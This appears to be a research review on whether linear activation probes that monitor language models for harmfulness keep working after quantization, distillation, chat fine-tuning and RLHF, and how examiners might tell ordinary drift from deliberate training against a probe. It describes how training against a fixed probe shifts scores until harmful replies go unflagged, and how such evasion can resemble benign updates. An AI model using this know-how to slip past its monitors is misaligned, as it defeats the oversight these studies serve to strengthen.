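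However, the researchers trained this classifier on labelled activations from all three versions of the same model, which an examiner may not have. Detection may depend heavily on such data. In a separate experiment, Izawa and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter that made a model report its own precision. The reports were always correct with the GPTQ settings used in training, but 8-bit models quantized with AWQ or round-to-nearest reported that they were 16-bit. Even within GPTQ, accuracy dropped sharply when the number of weights that share a step size changed. The researchers conclude that quantization leaves no universal trace and that each method leaves its own.

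### Emotions and neurons

A pilot by Jeong seems to show far more damage at 8 bits than Duan found. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) examines how emotions are arranged inside a model, such as whether "afraid" lies closer to "anxious" than to "proud". Jeong had two chat models write stories about 20 emotions and recorded the activation halfway through each story. For each emotion, Jeong averaged these activations and subtracted the average for neutral stories, which gave 20 directions and therefore 190 pairs. The pairs can then be ranked by similarity, once for the 16-bit version of a model and once for the 8-bit version.

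If quantization left the arrangement intact, the two rankings would have a correlation of 1. The correlation was 0.527 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.215 for Mistral 7B. Jeong concludes that 8-bit quantization rearranged most of Mistral's emotion geometry.

This conclusion is probably too strong. Each version wrote its own stories, so once their wording diverged, the activations came from different text. Duan and Izawa and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every version the same text. Elsewhere in the paper, Jeong gave Mistral's base and chat models the same text and found a correlation of 0.985. It would be surprising if 8-bit rounding disturbed the emotion representations far more than the training that turns a base model into a chat model.

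The story method is also very sensitive to its settings. Changing eight of them, including the layer and the number of prompts, reduced the correlation to 0.019 for Mistral and 0.033 for Llama. Jeong attributes this entirely to the settings, but the paper is inconsistent about whether one side of the comparison was 8-bit or 16-bit. The pilot tested only two models. It shows that an examiner could easily find "rearranged" emotions in a quantized model, but it doesn't show how much of the rearrangement was due to rounding.

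Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, reached almost the opposite conclusion by counting dead neurons, which are units inside a layer whose output stayed at or near zero on every example in their datasets. They compared 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of six models. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, 23.35% of neurons were dead at 16 bits, 23.45% at 8 bits and 23.43% at 4 bits. The other models' figures were equally stable.

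Other counts changed more. The number of neurons that contributed strongly to Mistral-7B's answers fell by a quarter at 4 bits, from 1,487 to 1,113, while in the smaller Phi-2 it rose from 966 to 1,104. Phi-2 also had 17% fewer pairs of highly correlated neurons at 8 bits than at 16. Singh and Sajjad saw no drastic change that should discourage developers from using quantization, which is a fair reading, particularly of the dead-neuron counts. But they report only totals, and the number of dead neurons would stay the same if 100 neurons died and 100 others became active. Their results are compatible with Duan's blurred features.

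### Why a probe can stay accurate

These results seem to conflict with the stable probes partly because the rounding differed. Duan's feature study used plain round-to-nearest with one step size per output channel, which is cruder than the NF4 format in his probe benchmark. The 12.4% survival rate at 4 bits therefore doesn't apply to the 4-bit models on which probes kept working. At 8 bits, where plain rounding does little harm, 99.1% of Gemma's features survived, which is consistent with the probe results.

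The two studies also use very different standards for damage. Suppose a probe has an AUC of 0.95, its scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, and quantization adds random noise to the scores. If the noise reduced the correlation between old and new scores to 0.9, the AUC would fall to about 0.91. A feature with that correlation would just fail Duan's test for survival, but that loss of AUC would not count as a big drop in his benchmark. The typical loss after quantization was far smaller, so probe scores probably tracked their old values more closely than the typical 6-bit feature did. One likely reason is that a probe combines information from the whole activation, so errors in individual features partly cancel out.

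The fingerprint is compatible with stable probes for a different reason. In a hypothetical example, harmful prompts score about 2 on a probe and harmless ones about −2, and quantization shifts every activation by 0.05 along a direction perpendicular to the probe's. The original activations normally vary by only 0.01 along that direction, so a classifier that uses it can separate the two versions perfectly, while the probe's scores don't change. Even along the probe's own direction, the same shift would be tiny next to the gap of 4 between harmful and harmless prompts. Unlike a frozen probe, Izawa and colleagues' classifier could use whichever directions best separated the versions.

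A yes-or-no distinction may also be easier to preserve than detailed knowledge. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that heavily quantized small models could still write rare words that they could no longer define. Citing Duan's results, the paper suggests that a single blurred feature remains usable, while a precise definition needs many weak features at once and fails sooner. This would help explain why a harmfulness probe outlasts many of the features around it, but the paper offers it only as a hypothesis and leaves testing it to future work.

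### What a sensitive anomaly test would flag

Izawa and colleagues' results suggest that quantized models would almost always fail a test for any difference from the original model's activations, which an examiner might use to avoid choosing a particular probe. Their classifier was nearly always right when given a single activation from the early or middle layers. In the late layers it was right a little over 80% of the time, but an examiner could combine results from hundreds of prompts, which would leave little doubt that the activations differ there too.

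Suppose an examiner checks 100 models. Nobody trained any of them against a probe, but 40 are quantized. A test that detects any alteration would flag all 40. If the examiner took those flags as signs of anti-probe training, the false positive rate would be 40%, before counting any fine-tuned models.

The examiner could set the alarm threshold above the drift that quantization normally causes, but the test would then miss anti-probe training that moved the activations less than that. None of the five studies trained a model against a probe, so they don't show how often this would happen. The right threshold would also vary. In Pythia at 6 bits, a threshold that suited layer 4 would be far too high for layer 2.

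If each quantization method leaves its own trace, the examiner also couldn't measure one quantized model and apply the result to all the others. To get around this, Izawa and colleagues suggest teaching a model what its unquantized state looks like and treating any departure from it as an anomaly, though they haven't tried it. That might work on unfamiliar formats, but it would also flag every fine-tune.

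An examiner might quantize the original checkpoint in the same way to check a failed probe, and doing so would give a better comparison here too. With round-to-nearest, the examiner needs only the developer's settings, because the same weights always round to the same values. GPTQ and AWQ also depend on the sample text used to calibrate them. Izawa and colleagues published theirs, 128 passages from a public collection of web pages, but an examiner would have to ask a commercial developer for its calibration text.

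## Is a rotated internal direction a sign of tampering, or what distillation normally does?

An examiner who has two checkpoints can compare their internals without using a probe. One simple method is to subtract the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful prompts in each model, then measure the angle between the two resulting directions. Tsatsos measured turns of 30 to 35 degrees in four ordinary distilled models, and probes fitted on the original models still ranked prompts about as well on the distilled ones. A turn of that size therefore doesn't by itself show that someone moved the model's representation of harm to evade a probe.

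### Eight successors of four base models

Tsatsos started from four base models, which had not yet been trained to chat: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek made a reasoning model from each by distillation, and each base model's own developer made a chat model from it.

Tsatsos fitted his probes on XSTest, whose 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts share many of the same alarming words. One safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, and its unsafe counterpart asks how to kill a person. A classifier that used only the text reached an AUC of 0.728 at best, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the probes. He sorted the prompts into eight groups by type, trained each probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth. He then froze the probes and applied them to the successors at the same layer.

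He also calculated the difference between the average activations for unsafe and safe prompts in each model, which he calls the model's safety direction. The angle in the table below is between the base model's safety direction and its successor's.

| Base model | Distilled: angle | Distilled: change in AUC | Chat: angle | Chat: change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
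| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

The safety direction rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC never fell by more than 0.011, and the size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC. On a second set of 2,474 prompts from other sources, the AUC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053.

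These averages are less precise than they look, because any two of the eight training sets share six groups. Tsatsos's confidence intervals for the distilled models reach as low as −0.045, and he warns that the intervals are too narrow. The probe also did worse on some topics than the averages suggest. When he used one fixed layer for Llama, the frozen probe's AUC on the distilled model fell by 0.125 on prompts about historical events, so an examiner who tested only those prompts would have reported a big drop.

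The old threshold worked less well after distillation than the ranking did. The probes flagged 38% to 68% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the distilled models, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models. An examiner who looked only at the false-positive rate could have concluded that distillation broke the probes.

### How much accuracy should a rotation cost?

Tsatsos compares his results with a simple geometric prediction. Imagine the successor's activations for safe and unsafe prompts as two round clouds of the same size. Their centres are a distance D apart, and the points in each cloud have a standard deviation of σ in every direction. A probe that points straight from one centre to the other produces scores whose averages are D apart. The class separation is that gap divided by the spread:

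d′ = D / σ

Now take an old probe whose direction differs from that line by an angle θ. Projected onto the old direction, the gap between the centres shrinks to D cos θ. The spread is still σ, because a round cloud is equally wide in every direction. The old probe's separation is therefore

(D cos θ) / σ = d′ cos θ

so it keeps a share of the separation equal to cos θ. A turn of 30 degrees leaves 87%.

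To convert this into an AUC, take one random unsafe prompt and one random safe prompt and subtract their scores. If the scores follow bell curves, this difference has an average of D and a standard deviation of σ√2. The AUC is the probability that the difference is above zero:

AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below x. If a refitted probe has an AUC of 0.93, its d′ is 2.09. Multiplying by cos 30° gives 1.81, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.90. The old probe's separation is 13% lower than the refitted probe's, but its AUC is only 0.03 lower.

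Under these assumptions, a 30-degree turn lowers AUC by at most 0.035, whatever the starting point. The turn must be at least about 36 degrees to lower AUC by 0.05, which is Duan's standard for a big drop. If a probe's AUC falls by more than 0.05 after a smaller turn, something else has probably changed too, such as how widely the prompts' scores are spread.

The next table applies the formula to Tsatsos's average figures for the distilled models, so the predictions are approximate.

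| Base model | Original probe on base model | Refitted probe on distilled model | Frozen probe on distilled model, predicted | Frozen probe on distilled model, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.881 | 0.833 | 0.875 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.930 | 0.886 | 0.897 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.923 | 0.889 | 0.903 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.958 | 0.932 | 0.942 |

The old probes did so well partly because the distilled models separated the two classes better than their base models did. For Qwen2.5-32B, this improvement would have offset the loss in performance predicted from the rotation. An examiner who compares a frozen probe's AUC only with its original AUC can't tell these two effects apart.

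The frozen probes also kept 88% to 98% of the separation available in the distilled models, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the cosines of the rotation angles. Tsatsos attributes the difference to part of the rotation being at right angles to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score.

For example, suppose the centres of the two clouds are 4 units apart along the probe's direction, and the spread is 1. In the successor they are still 4 units apart along that direction, but also 2.3 units apart along a second direction at right angles to it. The safety direction has turned by 30 degrees, but the old probe's scores for the two clouds are as far apart as before. A refitted probe could use the second direction too. If the clouds are round, its separation would be 4.6, and the old probe would have 87% of that, as predicted. If the prompts vary twice as much along the second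 direction, the extra gap helps less, so the refitted probe would reach only about 4.2 and the old probe would keep 96% of that.

Tsatsos calls this result exploratory. The excess over the cosine is based on four averages (p = 0.035). In the chat models, the frozen probes kept more than predicted in two families and less in the other two.

### Did unrelated directions turn as far?

A large angle would be more suspicious if the safety direction had turned much further than other directions. To check, Tsatsos built 38 control directions the same way, but with labels unrelated to safety. Each of the 35 ways to divide eight prompt groups into two sets of four gave one control direction. The other three separated prompts that start with "How" from those that don't, prompts with a capitalized word after the first from those without one, and long prompts from short ones.

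Someone training a model only to lower its harmfulness score would have no reason to move the direction that separates long prompts from short ones. After distillation, that direction had rotated further than the safety direction in all four families. The safety direction rotated more than the directions from all 35 group splits in three families, and less than all of them in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The margins were about 0.01 in cosine, or roughly one degree.

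Given these controls, a 30-degree rotation is only weak evidence of tampering. All four distilled models showed a rotation of about that size, and unrelated directions rotated about as far. If nearly every distillation produces such an angle, its likelihood ratio for tampering can't be much above 1, even if anti-probe training always produces it too.

The controls can also mislead an examiner who looks only at the ranking. A rule flagging any model whose safety direction turned more than all 35 control splits would have flagged three of these four ordinary models. The splits reuse the same eight groups, so they are not 35 independent comparisons, and a one-degree difference is too small to matter much.

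However, finding that control directions rotated about as much as the safety direction doesn't prove that an update was benign. Training against a probe could also rotate unrelated directions, since the same weights affect many of them. Tsatsos did not train any model against a probe, so his results can't show whether doing so would rotate the safety direction more than the controls.

### The angle depends on the coordinates

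The same two models can give very different angles depending on how the examiner scales the activations. Some of the numbers in an activation are typically far larger than the rest, and they dominate any angle calculated from the raw values. In the following toy example, each activation has two numbers, the first with a standard deviation of 100 across prompts and the second with a standard deviation of 1. Scaling divides each number by its standard deviation.

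| Direction in earlier model | Direction in later model | Angle from raw values | Angle after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 1) | (100, −1) | 1° | 90° |
| (10, 1) | (−10, 1) | 169° | 11° |

In the first row, the second number changes a lot, but the raw values don't show it. In the second row, a change that is small by the first number's usual standard looks like a near-complete reversal.

Tsatsos divided both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations for his main results. Dividing each model's activations by its own instead changed the cosines by at most 0.013 at the layers he used. Raw cosines were much less stable. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its distilled successor, they ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across the eight training sets (angles of 51 to 8 degrees), so an examiner could have reported either extreme for the same pair of models.

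Tsatsos compared each base model's probe weights with those of a probe refitted on the distilled model and got raw cosines of 0.67 to 0.77, or angles of 39 to 48 degrees. But two probes can differ even when the underlying representations agree, and he did not measure how much two probes fitted on the same model would differ. Without that measurement, an examiner can't tell how much of a 48-degree angle comes from the update.

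*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) studies which families of simple probes stay the same when an affine map (a linear map plus an offset) changes an activation's coordinates. Linear probes are one such family. If the map is reversible, every linear probe in the old coordinates has an equivalent in the new ones that gives the same scores, but the angles between directions can change.

An old probe can be useful even when the two models' activations have different numbers of dimensions, so there is no angle to measure between their directions. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) learned an affine map from the activations of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to those of a 70-million-parameter one, then applied the smaller model's probes to the mapped activations. Averaged over eight datasets, these probes were about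 as accurate as probes trained directly on the larger model.

### What fine-tuning keeps and what it repurposes

Other studies of base and chat models help explain how a probe can keep working while much else in the model changes. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) trained probes on base models to predict the models' numerical answers to questions about countries and occupations, such as what a country's average IQ is. They then applied the probes unchanged to the matching chat models, which often refuse such questions, and used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) to obtain answers for comparison.

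The old probes often predicted those answers about as well as probes fitted on the chat models. They did worse in some cases, especially for political figures and made-up names, but probes fitted on the chat models often did poorly there too. The study supports the idea that probes can keep working after chat training, but it covers three small chat models and numerical attributes, so it doesn't show that harmfulness probes will.

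The property being probed seems to matter a lot. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared how base and chat models represent truth and refusal. On the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness probes fitted on the base model scored from 2.3 percentage points lower to 3.8 points higher than probes fitted on the chat version.

The refusal direction changed far more. Removing the chat model's own refusal direction from its activations cut its refusal rate on harmful prompts from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction instead left it at 95%. An examiner who judged normal rotation by the truthfulness direction would find the change in the refusal direction suspicious, even though ordinary chat training caused both changes.

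Du and colleagues calculated the refusal direction from harmful and harmless prompts in nearly the same way as Tsatsos calculated his safety direction, yet they found very little similarity between the refusal directions in base and chat models. One possible reason is that they searched all layers and token positions for the direction that best controlled refusal, while Tsatsos always compared the same layer and tokens. If their search picked different layers or positions in the two models, that alone could lower the similarity.

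Chat training can also make existing features respond to different text. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on six base models and tested them on the matching chat models. Their performance fell by 7% to 8% in total. Switching to chat text accounted for about 5%, and switching to the chat model for only 2% to 3%.

Galichin and colleagues then looked at the 13% to 17% of tokens on which the two models' activations differed most. Of the features active in either model on such a token, only 10% to 50% were active in both. They call this feature drift, meaning that the chat model uses largely the same features but activates them in different places. These figures may somewhat understate the overlap, because the autoencoders keep only the 100 strongest features for each token, and a small change can push a weak feature out.

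Ordinary chat training can also replace most of the features that respond to harmful requests, a change that might be mistaken for tampering. Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 features in Gemma-2-2B that responded most to harmful prompts compared with harmless ones, first in the base model and then in the chat model. Only five features were on both lists. When they approximated the chat model's refusal direction using its own 64 features, removing that direction cut the share of safe responses from 100% to about 10%. Removing a direction built from the base model's 64 features cut it only to about 70%.

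An examiner might be more suspicious of a feature that appears only in the later model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that a standard tool, the crosscoder, reports many such features by mistake. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one list of features for two models, with a separate vector for each feature in each model. If a feature's base-model vector shrinks to zero, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model.

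On Gemma-2-2B, the standard crosscoder found 3,176 such features, but most were not specific to the chat model. Its training penalizes long vectors, and this penalty can shrink a base-model vector to zero even when the base model has the feature. The crosscoder can also represent one concept with different features in the two models. A version that limits the number of active features instead of penalizing vector length made far fewer of these mistakes. It still found real differences, including features for several kinds of refusal, though Minder and colleagues say it can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now activates on different text.

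### Why did these probes survive?

Duan's LoRA adapters caused big drops in over 40% of his probe tests, even though a small adapter is a much lighter intervention than distillation. No experiment has established why Tsatsos's probes did better, so the following explanations are conjecture.

The task may be part of the explanation. Tsatsos used XSTest, which was also the source of Duan's most robust monitor. But Bakker and Louizos saw clear losses on XSTest prompts, so the task is unlikely to explain everything.

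The studies also probed different tokens. Duan used the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, which normally belongs to the template marking where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Minder and colleagues found that 40% of the features specific to the chat model were active mainly on template tokens. Tsatsos gave every model plain text without a template and averaged activations over the last eight tokens. This may have avoided the tokens where fine-tuning changes activations most and smoothed out some of the remaining changes. Shire and Kim's more robust probes also averaged over many tokens. But the choice of tokens may not explain the different results, because Duan's probes did no better on activations from the model's responses, which lie outside the template.

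The starting model is a third possible explanation. Tsatsos's probes came from base models. All eight successors separated safe from unsafe prompts better than their base models did, and that improvement could make up for some of the rotation. Duan started from chat models, where the XSTest probes already had a median AUC of 0.993 before the update, so there was almost no room for a similar gain.

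Three of Tsatsos's four families are also Qwen models. Galichin and colleagues found that autoencoders transferred unusually well from Qwen's base models to its chat models, which they attribute to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data. That could make Qwen's successors an easy test for old probes. Llama's probes also kept working, but one other family is a small sample. A more informative experiment would apply both ways of reading tokens to the same models, tasks and updates.

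## Do safety fine-tuning and RLHF move activations as training against a probe would?

Safety fine-tuning and RLHF can move activations as training against a probe would, because they change how a model handles the harmful requests that a harmfulness probe is meant to detect. In most of the published measurements, the probe's scores rose after an update, so it caught more harmful prompts. A developer trying to evade the probe would want the scores to fall. They did fall after one public release of a Mistral chat model, and the share of harmful prompts that a probe caught dropped from 74% to 37%. Where researchers could separate the stages of training, supervised fine-tuning caused most of the movement. Preference training and reinforcement learning usually moved scores much less, though there are exceptions.

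### Why the two can look alike

Training a model against a fixed probe can lower the probe's scores by shifting the model's activations backwards along the probe's direction. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports an example of this. It tracks the scores that one probe, fixed throughout training, gave to the model's replies. The average score fell for both harmful and harmless replies until the probe no longer flagged any harmful ones, but the two kinds of reply remained separable.

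Safety training doesn't use a probe, but it can use the same prompts as training against one. A model that used to answer a request for bomb-making instructions must now refuse it, so its layers have to turn the same words into a different response. The weights that do this also process harmless prompts, so the activations on those prompts may shift too. If any of these shifts are along the probe's direction, the probe's scores change. The training rewards only the model's output, so nothing in it determines whether the scores go up or down.

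### How a whole set of scores can cross a threshold

Suppose a probe's scores for harmless and harmful prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, and its AUC is 0.97. A threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average score. The average score for harmful prompts is 2.66 standard deviations above that same average, so the probe catches 63% of them. The table shows what happens if the developer updates the model and keeps the threshold.

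| Change to all scores | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 63% | 0.97 |
| Up by half a standard deviation | 3.4% | 80% | 0.97 |
| Down by half a standard deviation | 0.24% | 43% | 0.97 |
| Stretched by 25% away from the harmless average | 3.1% | 79% | 0.97 |

The prompts keep their order, so the AUC stays the same. The shift multiplies the false positive rate more at strict thresholds, because so few harmless prompts lie beyond them. With a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts, the same upward shift raises the rate to 12.6%, which is 2.5 times the target, compared with 3.4 times at the stricter threshold.

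Shire and Kim tested whether a shift and a stretch are enough to explain what happens in real models. Their two-moment model uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the probe's scores on harmless prompts, before the update (μ₀, σ₀) and after it (μ₁, σ₁). It converts each old score into a predicted new one:

new score = μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) × σ₁ / σ₀

For example, suppose the harmless scores had a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold was −1.67. After the update, the mean is −3.8 and the standard deviation is 1.2. A prompt that used to score −2 was below the threshold, two standard deviations above the old mean. Its predicted new score is −3.8 + 2 × 1.2 = −1.4, so the probe would now flag it. The fraction of harmless prompts with predicted scores above the threshold is the predicted false-positive rate, which can be compared with the real one.

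Shire and Kim tested the model's predictions on nine updates, each measured at seven layers, and wrote down their success criteria before they had any scores. The predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 57 of the 63 cases, with a median error of about 6%. Many of the 63 cases involved little change, which makes them easy to predict. In the 22 cases where the false-positive rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the model came that close in 17, while a simpler version that allowed a shift but no stretch did so in only nine.

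The model needs the scores from after the update, so it can explain a change only once it has happened. A good fit also doesn't show that an update was benign, because training against a fixed probe moved the scores in much the same way, and the model might describe those changes equally well.

Shire and Kim also turned the idea into a check that needs only stored harmless prompts. It estimates the new false-positive rate from the means and standard deviations of the old and new scores, assuming both sets are normally distributed. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, it flagged 92% of the cases where the rate had at least doubled or halved, and cleared 90% of the rest. A standard statistical test for any difference between the old and new scores flagged 97% of the cases where the rate had changed that much, but also 46% of the others. Testing only whether a probe's scores have changed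 will therefore flag many updates that left the probe working almost as before.

### What sixteen public updates did to a probe

Shire and Kim drew their 18 main comparisons from 16 published updates, two of which they also tested on a second set of prompts. In each comparison, they froze the probe and its threshold, which they had set to give about 1% false positives. They averaged the results over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts, using one part of each split to set the threshold and the other to test it, to reduce the influence of any particular set of prompts.

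In ten of the 18 comparisons, the probe flagged at least twice as many harmless prompts after the update. In seven, the false positive rate stayed between half and double its earlier value, and in one it fell to less than half. The share of harmful prompts that the probe caught rose in all ten comparisons where false positives at least doubled, and in 14 of the 18 overall. It fell in the other four, by less than five percentage points in three of them.

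Higher detection did not mean the probe had become better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. After Mistral turned its first 7B base model into a chat model, the probe caught 79.1% of harmful prompts on one dataset, up from 39.6%. False positives also rose more than in any other update, because scores had risen for both kinds of prompt and more of each passed the original threshold. When Shire and Kim reset the threshold to flag 1% of the new model's harmless prompts, detection dropped to 35.1%.

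The count of ten is approximate. In four of those comparisons, the range across the random divisions extends below a factor of two. Eight of the ten come from a group of nine comparisons that mostly covered base models being turned into chat models and used plain text without a chat template. The other nine comparisons covered new versions of chat models and separate stages of post-training (the training that turns a base model into a finished assistant), and almost all used chat templates. Shire and Kim therefore can't say whether the kind of update or the input format explains the difference between the groups. At a 5% threshold, only five comparisons showed a doubling.

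The results don't seem specific to linear probes. A small neural network probe showed a doubling in seven of the first nine comparisons, compared with eight for the linear probe. As a control, Shire and Kim ran one unchanged model on two types of graphics processor, and the false-positive rate differed by less than 0.3%.

Scores can also move without any safety training. The probe flagged about three times as many harmless prompts on Llama 3.1 8B as on its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, though both are base models. Centred kernel alignment, a common measure of how similarly two models arrange the same inputs, was at least 0.993 at every layer the researchers measured. It equals 1 when two sets of activations match up to a rotation and a uniform change of scale, so an examiner who relied on it would not have expected the probe's results to change this much. Meta had also changed how the model handles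 the positions of tokens, so the new weights may not be the only cause.

### A public release that resembles evasion

False positives fell sharply in only one comparison, when Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 replaced v0.1. The probe's detection rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5% and its false-positive rate fell by about 95%, but its AUC hardly changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. It also flagged the safe but alarming prompts in XSTest about a quarter as often.

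These numbers fit a nearly uniform downward shift. If the scores for harmful and harmless prompts are each normally distributed and their spreads didn't change, the drop in detection corresponds to a shift of 0.98 standard deviations, and the drop in false positives to about 0.94. An examiner would see that the probe's detection rate had halved, and that both sets of scores had fallen together but were still easy to separate. Training against a fixed probe produced the same pattern.

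Mistral can't have trained v0.2 against this probe, because Shire and Kim fitted it themselves, using models that were already public. Training against a different harmfulness probe might also have lowered this one's scores, but nothing in the study suggests that Mistral did so. So a collapse in detection, even in the direction an evader would want, can't by itself establish that a probe influenced the training.

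The cause of the shift is still unknown. The chat template did not change, so a new input format can't explain it. But besides changing the weights in v0.2, Mistral raised a constant used to encode token positions and removed a limit that had restricted each layer's attention to the last 4,096 tokens. The corresponding update of Mistral's base model made the same two changes, and its false-positive rate stayed on target at the probe's main layer. So these changes are less likely to be the whole explanation, though that test used different prompts and the rate nearly tripled at another layer.

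It is also uncertain how often an examiner will meet such a case. Shire and Kim warn against generalizing from a single comparison, and the number of similar cases depends on how the probe reads the model. Their original probes averaged activations over the user's whole message. When they read only the last token of the formatted prompt and reselected the layer, false positives fell by at least half in two further updates, from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to its 3.1 version and from Qwen2-7B-Instruct to its 2.5 version. Both updates also changed the default text that precedes the user's message. The original probe had flagged more than twice as many harmless prompts after the same Llama update, so two examiners could report opposite movements, and only the one using the last-token probe would have reason to suspect evasion.

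### Does safety data move a probe more than general data?

Public releases combine many changes, so Shire and Kim's nine LoRA fine-tunes of the Mistral-7B base model make a cleaner comparison. The fine-tunes used three datasets: Alpaca, which contains general instructions, and HH-harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF, which were built for safety training. Each dataset supplied 6,400 examples, and the training settings were the same.

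For each model, the researchers calculated how far the average activation for harmless prompts had moved at the probe's layer, after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. They also calculated the cosine between that movement and the probe's direction, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Multiplying the distance by the cosine gives the movement along the probe's direction, the only part that affects the probe's scores. The products in the table are approximate because they use the study's published averages.

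| Training data | Steps | Length of movement | Cosine with probe direction | Movement along probe direction | Change in detection, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 25 | 28.9 | −0.001 | −0.04 | +3.9 |
| Alpaca | 100 | 17.5 | −0.001 | −0.02 | +3.4 |
| Alpaca | 400 | 16.1 | −0.003 | −0.05 | +2.9 |
| HH-harmless | 25 | 59.0 | +0.059 | +3.5 | +37.5 |
| HH-harmless | 100 | 27.2 | +0.049 | +1.3 | +22.0 |
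| HH-harmless | 400 | 23.3 | +0.057 | +1.3 | +21.3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 25 | 51.2 | +0.041 | +2.1 | +27.4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 100 | 22.3 | +0.035 | +0.8 | +10.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 400 | 25.1 | +0.046 | +1.2 | +19.0 |

Training on safety data disturbed the probe far more than training on Alpaca did. Averaged across layers, the false-positive rate differed from its target by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6 after training on Alpaca, and roughly 5 to 14 after training on safety data. This was partly because the safety models' activations moved further. Direction also mattered, since Alpaca moved activations a long way too, but almost entirely at right angles to the probe. Activations moved further after 25 steps on Alpaca than after 400 on PKU-SafeRLHF, yet detection rose by only 3.9 points with Alpaca, compared with 19 with PKU-SafeRLHF.

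A test that looks for unusual alignment with a probe's direction could mistake ordinary safety fine-tuning for training against the probe. Even the largest cosine in the table corresponds to an angle of about 87 degrees, but random directions in 4,096 dimensions are usually even closer to a right angle, with an average absolute cosine of 0.012. The safety models' cosines were larger than those of at least 93% of random directions, while Alpaca's were larger than those of at most 44%.

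The sign of the cosine is more informative than its size. In the safety models, harmless prompts moved towards the side that the probe treats as harmful. Shire and Kim offer this as an interpretation and haven't shown what caused it. Hiding harmful prompts from the probe would require moving them the other way. If detection collapses after an update, these results give the developer little support for blaming safety training.

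The experiment used only one base model and one training run for each collection, which limits that argument. The HH-harmless results are weaker still because, by step 400, that model had trained on conversations containing 7.9% of the harmless prompts and 6.1% of the harmful prompts used to measure the probe. The disturbance remained when the researchers removed the overlapping prompts. They found no exact overlap for PKU-SafeRLHF, so its comparison with Alpaca is more reliable, although none of their checks rules out paraphrases.

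Other kinds of safety training may also behave differently. The privacy training that damaged Duan's personal-information probes may be an example, but he mainly measured AUC, which can't show whether probe scores rose or fell as a group.

### Which stage of post-training moves the scores?

Developers rarely publish the intermediate versions between a base model and a finished chat model. The Allen Institute for AI published them for OLMo-2 and Tulu-3, which let Shire and Kim test each stage separately. They fitted a new probe for each stage, so the final detection rate in one row can differ from the initial rate in the next.

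| Step | False-positive rate multiplied by | Detection before | Detection after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2: base model to supervised fine-tuning | 5.87 | 71.0% | 89.8% |
| OLMo-2: supervised fine-tuning to DPO | 1.05 | 82.9% | 83.7% |
| OLMo-2: DPO to reinforcement learning | 1.06 | 83.1% | 83.5% |
| Tulu-3: supervised fine-tuning to DPO | 0.78 | 82.5% | 77.8% |
| Tulu-3: DPO to final model | 0.91 | 82.8% | 81.4% |

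The supervised step moved the operating point far more than any later step. It was also the only step that switched the input from plain text to a chat template, which may explain part of the change. With a probe on the last token, the false-positive rate stayed within bounds after this step but the AUC fell by 0.048, so the symptom again depended on the probe.

According to Shire and Kim, two anonymous conference submissions agree on the general pattern. *Fighting the drift*, the study of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B that also tried label-free maps, found that most of the gap between its frozen and refitted probes had appeared by the end of the supervised stage. *The base case* used OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B and set thresholds to flag 5% of harmless prompts. It found that updates to an already post-trained model moved the false-positive rate less than updates to a base model did.

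The same division appears in probes unrelated to harm. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave OLMo-2 7B a list of names, each paired with a task, and later asked for the task paired with one of them. Probe accuracy on this pairing rose from 78.7% to 95.3% with supervised fine-tuning, then levelled off. The model's own errors fell from 194 to 58 in 400 trials at the same stage, then only to 49 and 48 over the next two training stages.

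Later training stages don't generally seem to hide information from a refitted probe either. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) compares probes that judge whether statements are true on several versions of OLMo-3, at 7 and 32 billion parameters. It reports that the probes made fewer errors after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and the final stage than on the base model, however many labelled examples the researchers used to train them.

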